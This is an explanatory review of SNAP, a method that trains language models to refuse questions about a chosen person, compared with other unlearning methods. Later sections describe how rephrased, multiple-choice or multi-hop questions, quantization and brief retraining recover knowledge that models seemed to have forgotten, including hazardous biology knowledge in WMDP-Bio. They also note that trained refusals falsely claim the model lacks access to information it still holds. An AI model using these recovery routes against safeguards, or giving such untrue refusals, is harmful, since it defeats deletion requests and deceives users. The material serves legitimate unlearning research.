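# SNAP: unlearning selected knowledge in language models with negative instructions

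## What SNAP is for and how it trains a model to refuse

SNAP (Selective kNowledge unleArning Protocol) is a training method that makes a large language model decline questions about one chosen person or character while still answering other questions. Choi, Rim and two colleagues, from the South Korean university KAIST and Hyundai Motor Company, published it in *SNAP* (June 2024). Their worked example is Peter Parker, Spider-Man's alter ego. After SNAP training, a chat model that would normally discuss him at length replies that it has no access to information about him. The paper presents this as a form of machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model to behave as if chosen data had not been in its training. The method is unrelated to the attack that Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues described in *SNAP* (2022), which infers overall properties of a model's training data.

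### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and they memorise some of that text. This is a problem when the text is about someone who wants it removed. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a "right to be forgotten", and the California Consumer Privacy Act also requires companies to remove personal information on request. In 2021 the Korean chatbot Iruda drew a lawsuit after it disclosed real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites this case as one reason for studying the problem.

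Copyright is the other motive for unlearning. In their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. They also report that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and that a court later overturned the decision, so it is not yet clear how much the law will require of model developers. Peter Parker fits both motives because he stands in for a person who asks for deletion and is also intellectual property.

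The surest remedy is to remove the offending data and retrain the model from scratch, which researchers call exact unlearning. The strict definition of successful unlearning is based on this method. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, say that unlearning a portion F of the training data D succeeds when the updated model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained on D without F.

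Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model this way. Even Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 hours of GPU time to train, according to Eldan and Russinovich (2023) in *Who's Harry Potter?*, and a company that retrained for each request would need that much time again for every one. When the target is a person, F is also hard to specify, because nobody can list every sentence from which a model learned who Peter Parker is. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, explain that developers usually collect samples about the target and unlearn those instead. They consider unlearning a person much harder than removing particular passages, because a model's knowledge of one person is intertwined with its knowledge of others.

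### Two earlier methods

Jang and colleagues worked with passages. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the usual training loss of a language model is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token after reading the ones before it. The loss is small when the model predicts the passage well. Ordinary training nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers it, which is gradient descent. Jang and colleagues nudged them the other way on the passages they wanted gone, hence the name gradient ascent.

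They tried it on the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, with 200-token passages already known to be fairly easy to extract. A passage counted as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text from outside its training data. A few updates were enough, and the larger models lost little or none of their general ability. Forgetting many passages at once damaged that ability considerably, and forgetting them in chunks, one after another, worked better.

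Gradient ascent is imprecise because most of the words in a passage have nothing to do with the knowledge someone wants removed. Eldan and Russinovich, two Microsoft researchers who set out to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, give the example of Harry introducing himself. Penalising the model for correctly predicting "Harry" after "My name is" mostly harms what it has learned about introductions. Making one correct answer less likely also doesn't make a harmless answer the most likely one. If "Ron" becomes unlikely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model will switch to "Hermione".

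So they tried to estimate, for every token in the books, what a model that had not been trained on the novels would have predicted, and used those predictions as training targets. They first trained a copy of the model further on the novels, until it steered even neutral prompts towards Harry Potter. If a token's score rose in this copy, the books were probably the reason, so they lowered the token's original score by five times the rise. They also had GPT-4 produce a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the novels, each with a generic substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. They ran the original model on the text with the substitutes in place, lowered the scores as described, and took the highest-scoring token at each position as the new label. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to produce these labels when given the original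 text, which took about 150 steps and one GPU-hour. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model now began its answer, "Harry Potter is a British actor, writer, and director".

In the SNAP paper, Choi and colleagues object to this answer. They argue that such methods cut the link between a name and the facts attached to it, and the model fills the gap with an invented identity. In their example, a model introduces Peter Parker as a "professional cheese sculptor" living in the Swiss Alps. They accept that this may be welcome when someone is using the model to write a novel, but say it misleads people in daily use. When the target is a real person, they also warn that the made-up answer could expose private information about someone else.

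The Harry Potter model's own output supports the first part of the complaint. The SNAP paper cites a source for the second part but doesn't test it in any of its experiments. Eldan and Russinovich wanted the model to respond as if it had never read the books, and such a model might well guess that an unfamiliar English name belongs to an actor. SNAP was instead meant to make the model say that it doesn't know.

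### Building the training data

Choi and colleagues considered a simpler way to get such a reply, in which a developer writes a fixed rule that blocks questions about the target. But the number of rules, and the work of maintaining them, grows with each request. They chose instead to fine-tune the model on what they call negative instructions, which pair a question about the target with a reply saying that the model has no access to that information. Earlier work had suggested that a small number of good examples can redirect a chat model's behaviour. An earlier method, R-Tuning, trains a model to decline questions outside its knowledge, and SNAP applies that idea to questions that the model can answer.

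The questions and answers about the target that the model should no longer answer make up the forget set. GPT-4 writes the questions. For Peter Parker the authors used five prompts, asking for

- questions in general;
- questions covering who, what, where, when, why and how;
- questions about his relationships with other characters;
- open-ended questions;
- questions that describe him without using his name.

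Each call to GPT-4 asked for thirty questions, and the authors stopped after ten calls per prompt, so each prompt could yield at most 300 questions.

Many of these questions overlap. To reduce the overlap, the authors used a sentence encoder based on the language model BERT, which turns each question into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the questions are, with 1 meaning that the vectors point the same way. The authors kept only questions that scored below 0.75 against all the others. They also sorted the questions into four kinds, shown here with the number of each in the Peter Parker data. The retain set, in the last column, holds the questions the model should still answer.

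| Kind of question | Example from the forget set | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | "What material does Spider-Man use to create his web-shooters?" | 63 | 176 |
| Relational | "How does Peter Parker's relationship with Mary Jane Watson evolve?" | 129 | 72 |
| Open-ended | A request to discuss how changing times have shaped his character | 79 | 37 |
| Implicit | "What is the real identity of the web-slinging hero of New York?" | 29 | 15 |

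GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, since it was cheaper and the task did not require inventiveness. Its prompt told it to say that it had no access to information about the question and so could not answer. For the question about web-shooters, it wrote "I do not have access to information about Spider-Man's web-shooters" and a line declining to answer. The wording varies, and only some refusals open with an apology. Most name the subject of the question, though the refusal for the implicit example above refers only to "that information".

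A model that trains on refusals alone may learn to refuse much more than it should. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues built a retain set from questions as close to the target as they could get. They repeated the earlier procedure for the rest of the Marvel series. GPT-4 writes questions about Marvel with Peter Parker excepted, the 0.75 filter removes near-duplicates, and GPT-3.5 supplies normal answers. One question is "Who is the ruler of the Dark Dimension, whom Doctor Strange confronts?", and the answer names Dormammu. Choi and colleagues call these questions hard positives, adapting an idea from representation learning that a model learns more from examples that are easy to confuse than from examples that are plainly different. The hard positives are meant to show the model which questions close to the target it should still answer.

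When the target was Bill Gates, a real person with no fictional universe to draw on, the researchers had GPT-4 name the ten people and ten organisations most closely related to him, including Paul Allen, Warren Buffett and Microsoft. They then generated questions about these people and organisations and discarded any that concerned Gates himself.

The table shows that the forget set leans towards relational questions and the retain set towards factual ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that this is because there are only so many facts to ask about one character, but nearly endless connections to other characters. As a result, a relational question is more likely than a factual one to be paired with a refusal, apart from any effect of whom it concerns. Choi and colleagues leave the effect of question types to future work.

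The authors also rated 100 training examples from each set themselves. They judged 96.3% of the forget-set questions and all of the retain-set questions to be about the right subject, and found the assigned kind correct for 78.7% of the forget-set examples and 95.7% of the retain-set examples. They did not check whether the answers were accurate, because they lacked the expert knowledge, and nobody else did either. The normal answers in the retain set are therefore GPT-3.5's, including its mistakes, and may differ from what the model would have said before training.

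### The training objective

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + L_r(\theta) + \lambda \, SW(\theta, \theta_{\text{init}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights during training and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ for the weights at the start. This objective follows a pattern described by Xu and colleagues, in which most optimisation-based unlearning methods combine a loss on what the model should forget, a loss on what it should keep, and sometimes a penalty for moving away from the original weights. SNAP gives the two losses equal weight.

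The first term, $L_f$, is the loss on the forget set. For a training example of $T$ tokens it is

$$L_f = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Apart from the division by $T$, this is the quantity that Jang and colleagues raised on the text they wanted the model to forget. SNAP instead lowers it on a refusal, just as one would to teach a chat model any other reply.

$L_f$ therefore does not directly lower the probability of the true answer. It does so indirectly at the start of the reply, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one. As an apology or "I do not have access" becomes more likely, other openings become less likely. But if a reply does begin "Spider-Man makes his web-shooters from", no part of the loss discourages the model from finishing the sentence correctly. Training on refusals may still disturb that continuation as a side effect,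 because the weights are shared.

$L_r$ is the same next-token loss on the retain set, where each text is a Marvel question and its normal answer. It trains the model to answer questions about Doctor Strange, while $L_f$ trains it to refuse questions about Peter Parker.

The third term is a penalty that grows as the distribution of the model's weights moves away from its starting point, measured by an approximation to the Wasserstein distance. This distance reflects how far mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. The authors added the penalty because fine-tuning can change a model's weights drastically and harm abilities unrelated to the target. The factor $\lambda$ scales the penalty, and they set it to 0.1.

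Training with SNAP takes very little computing. Choi and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each set for training, keeping the four kinds in proportion, and held back the rest for evaluation. They also wrote multi-hop questions, which reach the target through an intermediate fact, and used those only for testing. They updated the weights of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a batch size of 32. Training on a first target took four or five passes over the data, or a few dozen weight updates at most. This took about two hours on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card.

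### One paper, two methods

The paper's current page on the preprint server arXiv shows a different method, so a reader who wants SNAP has to open version 1, posted on 18 June 2024. On 4 December 2024, Choi, Rim and colleagues replaced that version with a rewritten paper titled *Opt-Out* (2024). The paper also appears under the new title in the July 2025 proceedings of ACL, one of the main conferences on language processing. In the rewritten version, they no longer train the model to refuse. They use a loss that lowers the probability of the true answers, and keep the related retain data and the Wasserstein penalty.

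## The case for SNAP: what the 2024 experiments found

Choi and colleagues judged the trained models by how often they refused. They asked about Peter Parker, about the rest of the Marvel series, and about 300 unrelated things drawn from databricks-dolly-15k, a public collection of instructions that people wrote by hand. If $r(S)$ is the share of questions in a set $S$ that a model refuses, the three scores are

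$$\text{UA} = r(\text{forget set}), \qquad \text{RA} = 1 - r(\text{retain set}), \qquad \text{TA} = 1 - r(\text{general set}).$$

The letters stand for unlearning accuracy, retaining accuracy and testing accuracy. A perfect model would refuse every question about Peter Parker and no others, scoring 100% on all three. The original chat models refused nothing, so they scored 0%, 100% and 100%.

### The Peter Parker test

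The researchers compared SNAP with three alternatives, training each model three times with different random seeds and averaging the results. The figures below are percentages, with the spread across runs after the ± sign. The average covers the four columns before it, including a separate UA for multi-hop questions.

| Model | Method | UA | UA, multi-hop | RA | TA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
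| Llama-2 | Prompting | 22.3 | 42.0 | not given | not given | not given |
| Llama-2 | Euclidean | 60.8 ± 8.9 | 56.0 ± 2.7 | 93.7 ± 2.9 | 95.0 ± 1.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama-2 | Fisher | 93.9 ± 0.8 | 94.3 ± 3.5 | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 5.4 | 88.9 |
| Llama-2 | SNAP | 94.0 ± 1.7 | 93.3 ± 4.2 | 96.0 ± 0.0 | 80.2 ± 4.1 | 90.9 |
| Mistral | Prompting | 8.0 | 6.0 | not given | not given | not given |
| Mistral | Euclidean | 87.0 ± 3.2 | 90.7 ± 5.9 | 84.1 ± 2.6 | 75.1 ± 3.7 | 84.2 |
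| Mistral | Fisher | 93.6 ± 2.0 | 98.0 ± 1.0 | 92.9 ± 4.3 | 65.9 ± 7.8 | 87.6 |
| Mistral | SNAP | 95.8 ± 2.0 | 97.0 ± 3.0 | 90.2 ± 1.9 | 70.4 ± 4.8 | 88.4 |

Prompting involves no training. Before each question, the researchers instructed the model to answer as well as it could, unless the question concerned Peter Parker or Spider-Man, in which case it should say it didn't know. Llama-2 followed the instruction on fewer than a quarter of the target questions and Mistral on fewer than a tenth. Mistral tended to say that it couldn't answer and then answer anyway.

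The gap between prompting and SNAP is the paper's best evidence for the method. After training on only 100 refusals and 100 normal answers, both models refused nearly every question about Peter Parker and still answered at least nine in ten questions about his fellow characters. Instructing the models in the prompt to behave this way had mostly failed.

The other two alternatives also fine-tune the model, but restrain it differently. Euclidean regularization penalises the straight-line distance between the current weights and the original ones. With this penalty, Llama-2 still answered general questions, but it also still answered about 39% of the Peter Parker questions. Choi and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong.

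Fisher forgetting comes from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), a paper on image classifiers. The original method uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. It adds random noise to the weights, with the most noise going to those that matter least for the data to be kept. The version in the SNAP paper seems to differ, in that it uses Fisher information to slow down changes to the weights that matter most for the retain set.

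SNAP's lead over Fisher forgetting is small. The averages differ by 2.0 points on Llama-2 and 0.8 on Mistral, while the paper gives them spreads of 2.5 to 3.8 points. Those spreads are probably too wide, because each is the mean of the spreads in the four columns, and variations in different columns partly cancel when the scores are averaged. Even so, three runs are too few to establish a lead of this size. On Llama-2, nearly all of the lead comes from TA, and the two methods score the same on refusing questions about Peter Parker. On Mistral, Fisher forgetting did better than SNAP on the Marvel questions.

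Choi and colleagues also object to Fisher forgetting because storing the Fisher information matrix takes so much memory. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model, so nobody stores all of it. Golatkar and colleagues kept only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. Choi and colleagues presumably used a similar shortcut, since they ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. They give no memory figures, and SNAP's saving may be roughly one extra copy of the model.

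All three trained methods seem to use SNAP's questions and refusals, so the table mostly compares ways of restraining the same kind of training. The researchers did not run gradient ascent or the Harry Potter method, even though they developed SNAP because of the made-up answers that the Harry Potter method produces.

### Effects on everything else

SNAP's weakest score is TA. After training, Llama-2 refused about 20% of the general questions unrelated to Marvel and Mistral refused about 30%, though neither model had refused any of them before. Both models refused these questions more often than questions about other Marvel characters, probably because the only normal answers in their training data were about Marvel. A company could hardly deploy a chatbot that claimed to have no information about a fifth of ordinary topics.

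Choi and colleagues also ran nine standard benchmarks covering language, common sense, reading comprehension, general knowledge and mathematics. Llama-2's average fell from 55.98 to 53.36 and Mistral's from 62.46 to 59.83, so each model kept more than 95% of its original score. The losses were uneven. Llama-2 lost about six points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and Mistral lost about six on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text. The researchers note that mathematics and science hardly suffered, but Llama-2 dropped three points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and its mathematics score had little room to fall because it started under 30%.

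These averages are reassuring about the models' underlying abilities, but they don't measure whether a model will answer a user. Most of the benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answer options, so a model can do well on them without writing a reply. The trained Llama-2 with the highest benchmark average in the paper, 55.19, was a version trained without the retain set, and it refused 98% of the general questions.

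### Harder tests

The multi-hop questions leave out Peter Parker's name. One asks whether "the high school student who gained arachnid abilities" ever worked as a newspaper photographer. SNAP's training did not include questions of this type, but UA was 93.3% on Llama-2 and 97.0% on Mistral. This is evidence that the models did not simply react to the name.

The researchers explain that a model can refuse a question without working through its steps, as long as it recognises that the question calls for a refusal. The model had been trained on some similar questions, as roughly ten of the 100 in the forget set also described Peter Parker without naming him. The awkward implication is that the model must still connect such descriptions with him, unless it is responding to something cruder, such as any mention of spiders.

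A developer who receives one deletion request will probably receive more, so Choi and colleagues had Mistral unlearn Peter Parker, Black Panther and Doctor Strange, first all together and then one after another. Training on all three together gave results similar to those for one. In the sequential test, the scores stayed steady, and the later targets took one or two passes over the data, fewer than the first. RA rose at the third target, which the researchers attributed to the similar Marvel questions used each time.

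That explanation also raises a doubt about the test. The prompts for Doctor Strange's retain set excluded only him, so the set could include normal answers about Peter Parker, whom the model had just learned to refuse to discuss. The researchers don't say whether they removed these questions, though the steady UA suggests that any that remained did little harm. Three characters from one fictional universe are also a small sample of what a large service might have to handle.

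The test on Bill Gates is closer to a real deletion request. UA reached 98.3% on Llama-2 and 97.2% on Mistral, with RA at 96.5% and 93.7%. TA was 77.6% and 76.9%, so the models again refused more than a fifth of the unrelated questions. The method isn't limited to fictional characters, but Choi and colleagues picked Gates because the models knew him well and plenty had been written about him. Most people who ask for deletion are much less famous, and GPT-4 may not know enough about them to write hundreds of questions or to name twenty people and organisations close to them.

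### What the scores leave out

UA, RA and TA all depend on a single observation, which is whether the model refused. None of them measures what the model knows.

A crude filter in front of an unmodified Llama-2 could score almost exactly what SNAP scored on that model. Suppose the filter returns a stock refusal whenever a question seems to be about Peter Parker. Out of 100 questions of each kind, it blocks 94 about Peter Parker, 4 about other Marvel characters and 20 general ones. The system would score 94 on UA, 96 on RA and 80 on TA, even though the model's weights are unchanged and it would still talk freely about Spider-Man without the filter. RA would still be 96 if the model answered 40 of the 96 unblocked Marvel questions incorrectly.

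A model that has lost every fact about Peter Parker and invents an answer each time, like the one about the cheese sculptor, has a UA of zero. This ranking is right for SNAP's stated aim of a chatbot that declines politely, but backwards for someone who wants the information gone from the model.

The scores come from *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), where they had a different meaning. Jia, Liu and colleagues used them for image classifiers, so accuracy was the share of images that a model labelled correctly. They compared every score with that of a model retrained without the forgotten data, and warned that a higher UA is "not necessarily better". In a separate experiment, Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from a standard image collection and retrained. The new model still labelled about 81% of those images correctly, because it had learned from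 similar ones. A baseline that only deleted the class from the possible outputs got all 100 wrong, which looks like more thorough forgetting when measured by UA.

Nobody has retrained Llama-2 on data that excludes Spider-Man, so the right target for SNAP's UA is unknown. Such a model might refuse, guess or make something up. Jia and colleagues also checked forgetting with a membership inference attack, which tries to infer from a model's confidence whether it was trained on a given example. Choi and colleagues adopted UA, RA and TA but not this check.

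They also don't describe how they decided which replies were refusals. A person could have read them, another model could have sorted them, or a program could have searched for phrases such as "do not have access". The choice matters for replies that decline and then answer. Mistral's low score under prompting suggests that these did not count as refusals.

A reply can change substantially after SNAP and still count as a success under RA. In one of the paper's examples, the original Mistral's reply stated that the Marvel siblings Quicksilver and Scarlet Witch were born in the fictional country of Sokovia. After SNAP, the reply instead described them as the children of the villain Magneto. RA counts both replies as successes, and it would count a nonsensical reply as one too.

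Parts of the set-up probably inflated the scores. The test questions, except the multi-hop and general ones, came from the same GPT-4 prompts as the training questions. Choi and colleagues tuned their training settings to maximise UA and RA, and do not mention using separate questions for this. They did not tune for TA, which is the lowest score.

The test may also have included the training questions. Excluding those 100 questions should have left 200 in each set, but Mistral's UA of 95.78% is possible with three runs on 300 questions and not with three runs on 200. If the test did include them, and the models refused all 100, UA on the rest would be 91% for Llama-2 and about 94% for Mistral, so the main result would still hold.

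*Opt-Out*, the same researchers' rewrite of the paper, replaced all three scores with a single forgetting score. This combined the probability the model assigned to the true answer, the overlap between its reply and that answer, and whether it rated a correct answer above similar wrong ones. The researchers also added a membership inference test and tried prompting again on newer models. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting raised the forgetting score from 45.5 to 64.8 and lowered benchmark results by less than one point, while their new training method reached 87.8. Prompting barely helped on the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. The scales differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2024 figures, but the advantage of training over prompting evidently depends on how well the model already follows instructions.

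## Does a trained refusal count as forgetting?

SNAP's own scores count only refusals, and researchers disagree about whether a refusal is enough. Some judge a model by what it tells its users. They argue that when a user asks about someone whose data the developer deleted, a clear refusal is better than an invented biography or nonsense, and that the person is protected as long as the facts never come out. SNAP relies on this reasoning, and *Editing as Unlearning* (AAAI 2026) likewise treats unlearning as a kind of editing that changes the model's answer into a refusal.

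Others want the knowledge removed, because a model that refuses a plain question may still reveal the facts when someone rephrases the question, makes it multiple choice or trains the model a little further. This view is closer to the strict definition of unlearning, which compares the model with one never trained on the data.

In the SNAP paper, the researchers list among their contributions that they "successfully remove Peter Parker" from the model, but they acknowledge in the limitations section that knowledge is "not completely removed from the model parameters" and that the model has learned to avoid answering. They say this may be considered a problem of alignment (how a model behaves, rather than what knowledge it contains), but find the results satisfactory for practical use. The best evidence on how much knowledge such a model retains comes from related methods, including the one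 they developed next.

### How Opt-Out trains and measures forgetting

The loss that replaced refusal training in *Opt-Out* is an existing one, negative preference optimization (NPO):

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a question from the forget set, $y$ is its true answer, and $p_{\text{init}}$ is the original model's probability for that answer. At the start of training $r$ is 1, and the loss pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. A factor of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ scales this push and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

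With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value in *Opt-Out*, NPO's push against the answer weakens slowly. It keeps two-thirds of its full strength when the answer has become a thousand times less likely, and about 18% when the answer has become ten billion times less likely, which only requires each token of a ten-token answer to become ten times less likely. NPO is gentler than gradient ascent but can still ruin a model. When Choi, Rim and colleagues used it without any retain data, the model's replies to questions it should still have answered had nothing in common with the correct answers, so Opt-Out still needs retain data.

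The researchers also built a larger dataset, ELUDe, with questions about 20 famous people the model should forget and 144 people linked to them that it should remember. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, so the answers have a source, unlike SNAP's. When the researchers checked the data for one person, 99.7% of the forget-set answers matched the passage, but only 85.7% of the questions were about that person. For example, one question asked what Cristiano Ronaldo's mother did for a living.

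SNAP's forgetting score, Forget Quality, is the harmonic mean of three measurements, so a poor result on any one of them lowers the whole score.

- **Probability** is $p_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the true answer. It is the typical probability the model gives to each token of that answer when it has already been given the tokens before it.
- **Overlap** (ROUGE-L recall) is the share of the true answer's words that appear, in the same order, in the reply the model writes.
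- **Truth ratio** compares the probability of false versions of the answer with that of a correct paraphrase. It rises as the model loses its preference for the correct one.

Low probability and low overlap count as forgetting, so the researchers subtract both from 100% before combining them with the truth ratio. Retain Quality uses the same kinds of measurement, with the directions reversed, on material the model should still know.

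### What refusal training left behind

The tested method most similar to SNAP is IDK+RT, which Choi, Rim and colleagues compared with Opt-Out. It trains the model to give "I don't know" replies on the forget set and normal answers on the retain set. Unlike SNAP, it has no Wasserstein term and picks its replies at random from 100 stock refusals, such as "I'm not informed on that matter", instead of fitting them to each question. It was also tested on newer models.

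The table gives percentages for the forget set. The last column is the accuracy of a membership test, explained below.

| Model | Method | Probability | Overlap | Truth ratio | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 40.7 | 63.7 | 46.4 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 26.5 | 13.5 | 47.4 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IDK+RT | 34.5 | 4.7 | 62.6 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opt-Out | 2.2 | 6.3 | 75.4 | 48.6 |
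| Phi-3.5-mini | Original | 11.1 | 64.6 | 36.6 | not given |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Prompting | 8.2 | 57.2 | 33.2 | not given |
| Phi-3.5-mini | IDK+RT | 44.4 | 8.7 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Opt-Out | 5.2 | 9.9 | 57.0 | 49.1 |

Judged by its replies, Llama forgot slightly more under IDK+RT than under Opt-Out. But the true answers stayed nearly as probable as before, and more probable than when the researchers simply told the original model to withhold them. This is the weakness already noted in SNAP's loss, which does little to discourage a true answer once the model has begun it. The probability measurement gives the model the beginning of the true answer.

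On Phi the probability of the true answers quadrupled. Refusal training is unlikely to have taught Phi new facts about people it was supposed to forget. ELUDe's answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo was born on 5 February 1985", so a model that has learned this format can predict most of the words even if it can't predict the date. Phi learned the format from the retain data, and the probability of the retain-set answers also rose, from 11.3% to 56.7%. A probability of 34.5% or 44.4% therefore doesn't show how much knowledge remains. Opt-Out's very low probabilities are still informative, because its models assigned probabilities of 42.4% and 54.1% to the retain-set answers, which have the same format.

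The truth ratio is less sensitive to format because the true and false answers share a template, and refusal training scores better on it. Under IDK+RT, the ratio moved towards forgetting on both models, and on Phi it moved further than under Opt-Out. Prompting hardly changed it on Llama. IDK+RT therefore changed more than the first few words of a reply.

Some of that change looks like general damage, though, because the models also became worse at telling true statements from false ones about the people they were meant to remember. IDK+RT lowered the retain-set truth score, where higher is better, from 50.7 to 39.0 on Llama and from 61.1 to 37.8 on Phi. Opt-Out lowered the retain-set scores about as much, but on Llama its effect on the forget set was nearly three times as large. On Phi the two effects were about equal.

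These differences are easy to miss in the combined score. IDK+RT's Forget Quality comes to about 72 on Llama, against 88 for Opt-Out, and about 69 on Phi, against 76. The original Phi scored about 45, so IDK+RT greatly improved the score even though it made the true answers four times as probable.

In the membership test, a classifier tried to tell forget-set items from items that had not been used in training. The ideal accuracy is 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier scored well above that against IDK+RT, but within about two points of it against every other method that used retain data. However, the comparison items were paraphrases of the forget set, so they concerned the same people and facts. The classifier was probably detecting traces of particular wordings, perhaps left by the refusal training. This is weak evidence that the model remembers the person, but it suggests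 that unlearning by refusal leaves a detectable mark. Refusals can also reveal what a developer has deleted, according to *Extracting Forgotten Prompts* (September 2026).

### Asking again

The case for refusals rests partly on honesty, since a model that declines is not making anything up. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) accept that point in *Unlearners Can Lie*, but their "honest unlearning" also requires a model to have lost the knowledge and to acknowledge the loss consistently when asked repeatedly. An invented answer fails this test, and so does a refusal from a model that retains the knowledge. SNAP's usual reply, that the model does "not have access" to the information, is untrue if the information is still there, whereas "I won't discuss him" would be accurate.

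Gu and colleagues tested a refusal-training method called IDK+AP on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. After the training, Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral, refused many open questions, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice versions stayed high. The paper gives exact figures for a second model, which it calls LLaMA-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. That model's accuracy was 71.09% before training and 70.70% after, where guessing would give 25%.

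The second model also refused few open questions, with its refusal rate rising from 5.92% to only 15.01%. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it didn't know, it stood by 35.46% of its refusals. Multiplying the two rates shows that it refused about 5.3% of the questions twice. The same calculation gives 5.6% for the original model, so the training didn't increase the share of questions refused both times.

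Some of this may not apply to SNAP. The follow-up accepts only a yes or a no, so a model that backs down has not yet revealed anything. The refusals in training concerned weapons and bioterrorism, while the test questions cover biology more broadly, which may be why so few of them led to a refusal. SNAP's refusals covered its target far more fully. But the multiple-choice result is hard to explain away, and the SNAP experiments included no multiple-choice questions about Peter Parker.

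### Asking indirectly

SNAP-trained models also refused nearly all multi-hop questions. Four months after the SNAP paper, three of its four researchers and a new colleague examined such replies in *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024). They trained models to forget roughly 500 single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked questions that depend on those facts, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. They checked whether the right answer was still the model's top prediction, whatever it replied.

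| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| NPO with retain data | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| DPO with retain data | 65.4 | 90.3 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, so it is partly refusal training. It did about as well as NPO on direct questions, and both left the right answer extractable for nine in ten multi-hop questions. On Phi-3.5-mini, DPO reduced the overlap between the model's replies and the true multi-hop answers from 52.6% to 6.7%, but the share of answers that could be extracted rose from 81.4% to 91.1%. Judged by replies alone, this would have looked like excellent forgetting. The model had also nearly stopped answering the multi-hop questions it was supposed to keep answering.

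Extraction probably overstates what the models know, because some multi-hop answers are easy to guess. In one of the paper's examples, the original Llama places a French rugby club in the United Kingdom and still correctly answers that the club's country is in Europe. How far forgetting should spread is also debatable. Someone who wants a model to forget Elon Musk may not need it to forget every fact connected to him.

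The remedy in *Breaking Chains*, a system called MUNCH, brings the refusal back. It splits a multi-hop question into simpler ones, has the original model answer each, and measures how unlikely those answers are under the unlearned model. If any answer is unlikely enough, MUNCH returns an "I don't know" response. Adding MUNCH to NPO on Llama cut the extraction rate from 90.0% to 7.4%. But the developer has to keep the original model running and store a list of the forgotten facts, which would be hard to reconcile with a request for deletion. *Breaking Chains* acknowledges that the knowledge stays in the model's weights.

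NPO has trouble with other indirect questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods, none of them refusal training, on questions with different logical structures. NPO removed 71.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's original accuracy on direct questions but only 26.8% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a denied consequence. Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, restored 82.3% of the direct answers that NPO seemed to have removed. So a developer who rejects SNAP because the knowledge remains in the weights can't assume that NPO removes it.

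### What further training brings back

Relearning is a harder test, which trains the model briefly on the forgotten material to see how fast the knowledge returns. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to examine the strict definition of unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone, which is the model that retraining without the unwanted data would produce. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

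By that standard, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean nearly perfectly. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model recovered Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. The team found the same pattern when unlearning multiplication and division.

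SNAP also trains the model on outputs, but its targets are cruder, since a refusal is only a guess at what a model never trained on text about Spider-Man would output. If near-perfect imitation leaves so much knowledge in the model, a few dozen updates on refusals very probably do too. But Lee and colleagues did not test refusal training, and a whole language is very different from facts about one character. The danger is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download and train, such as the Llama and Mistral models in the SNAP experiments. If a company keeps its weights private and allows no outside training, its users cannot carry out this particular attack.

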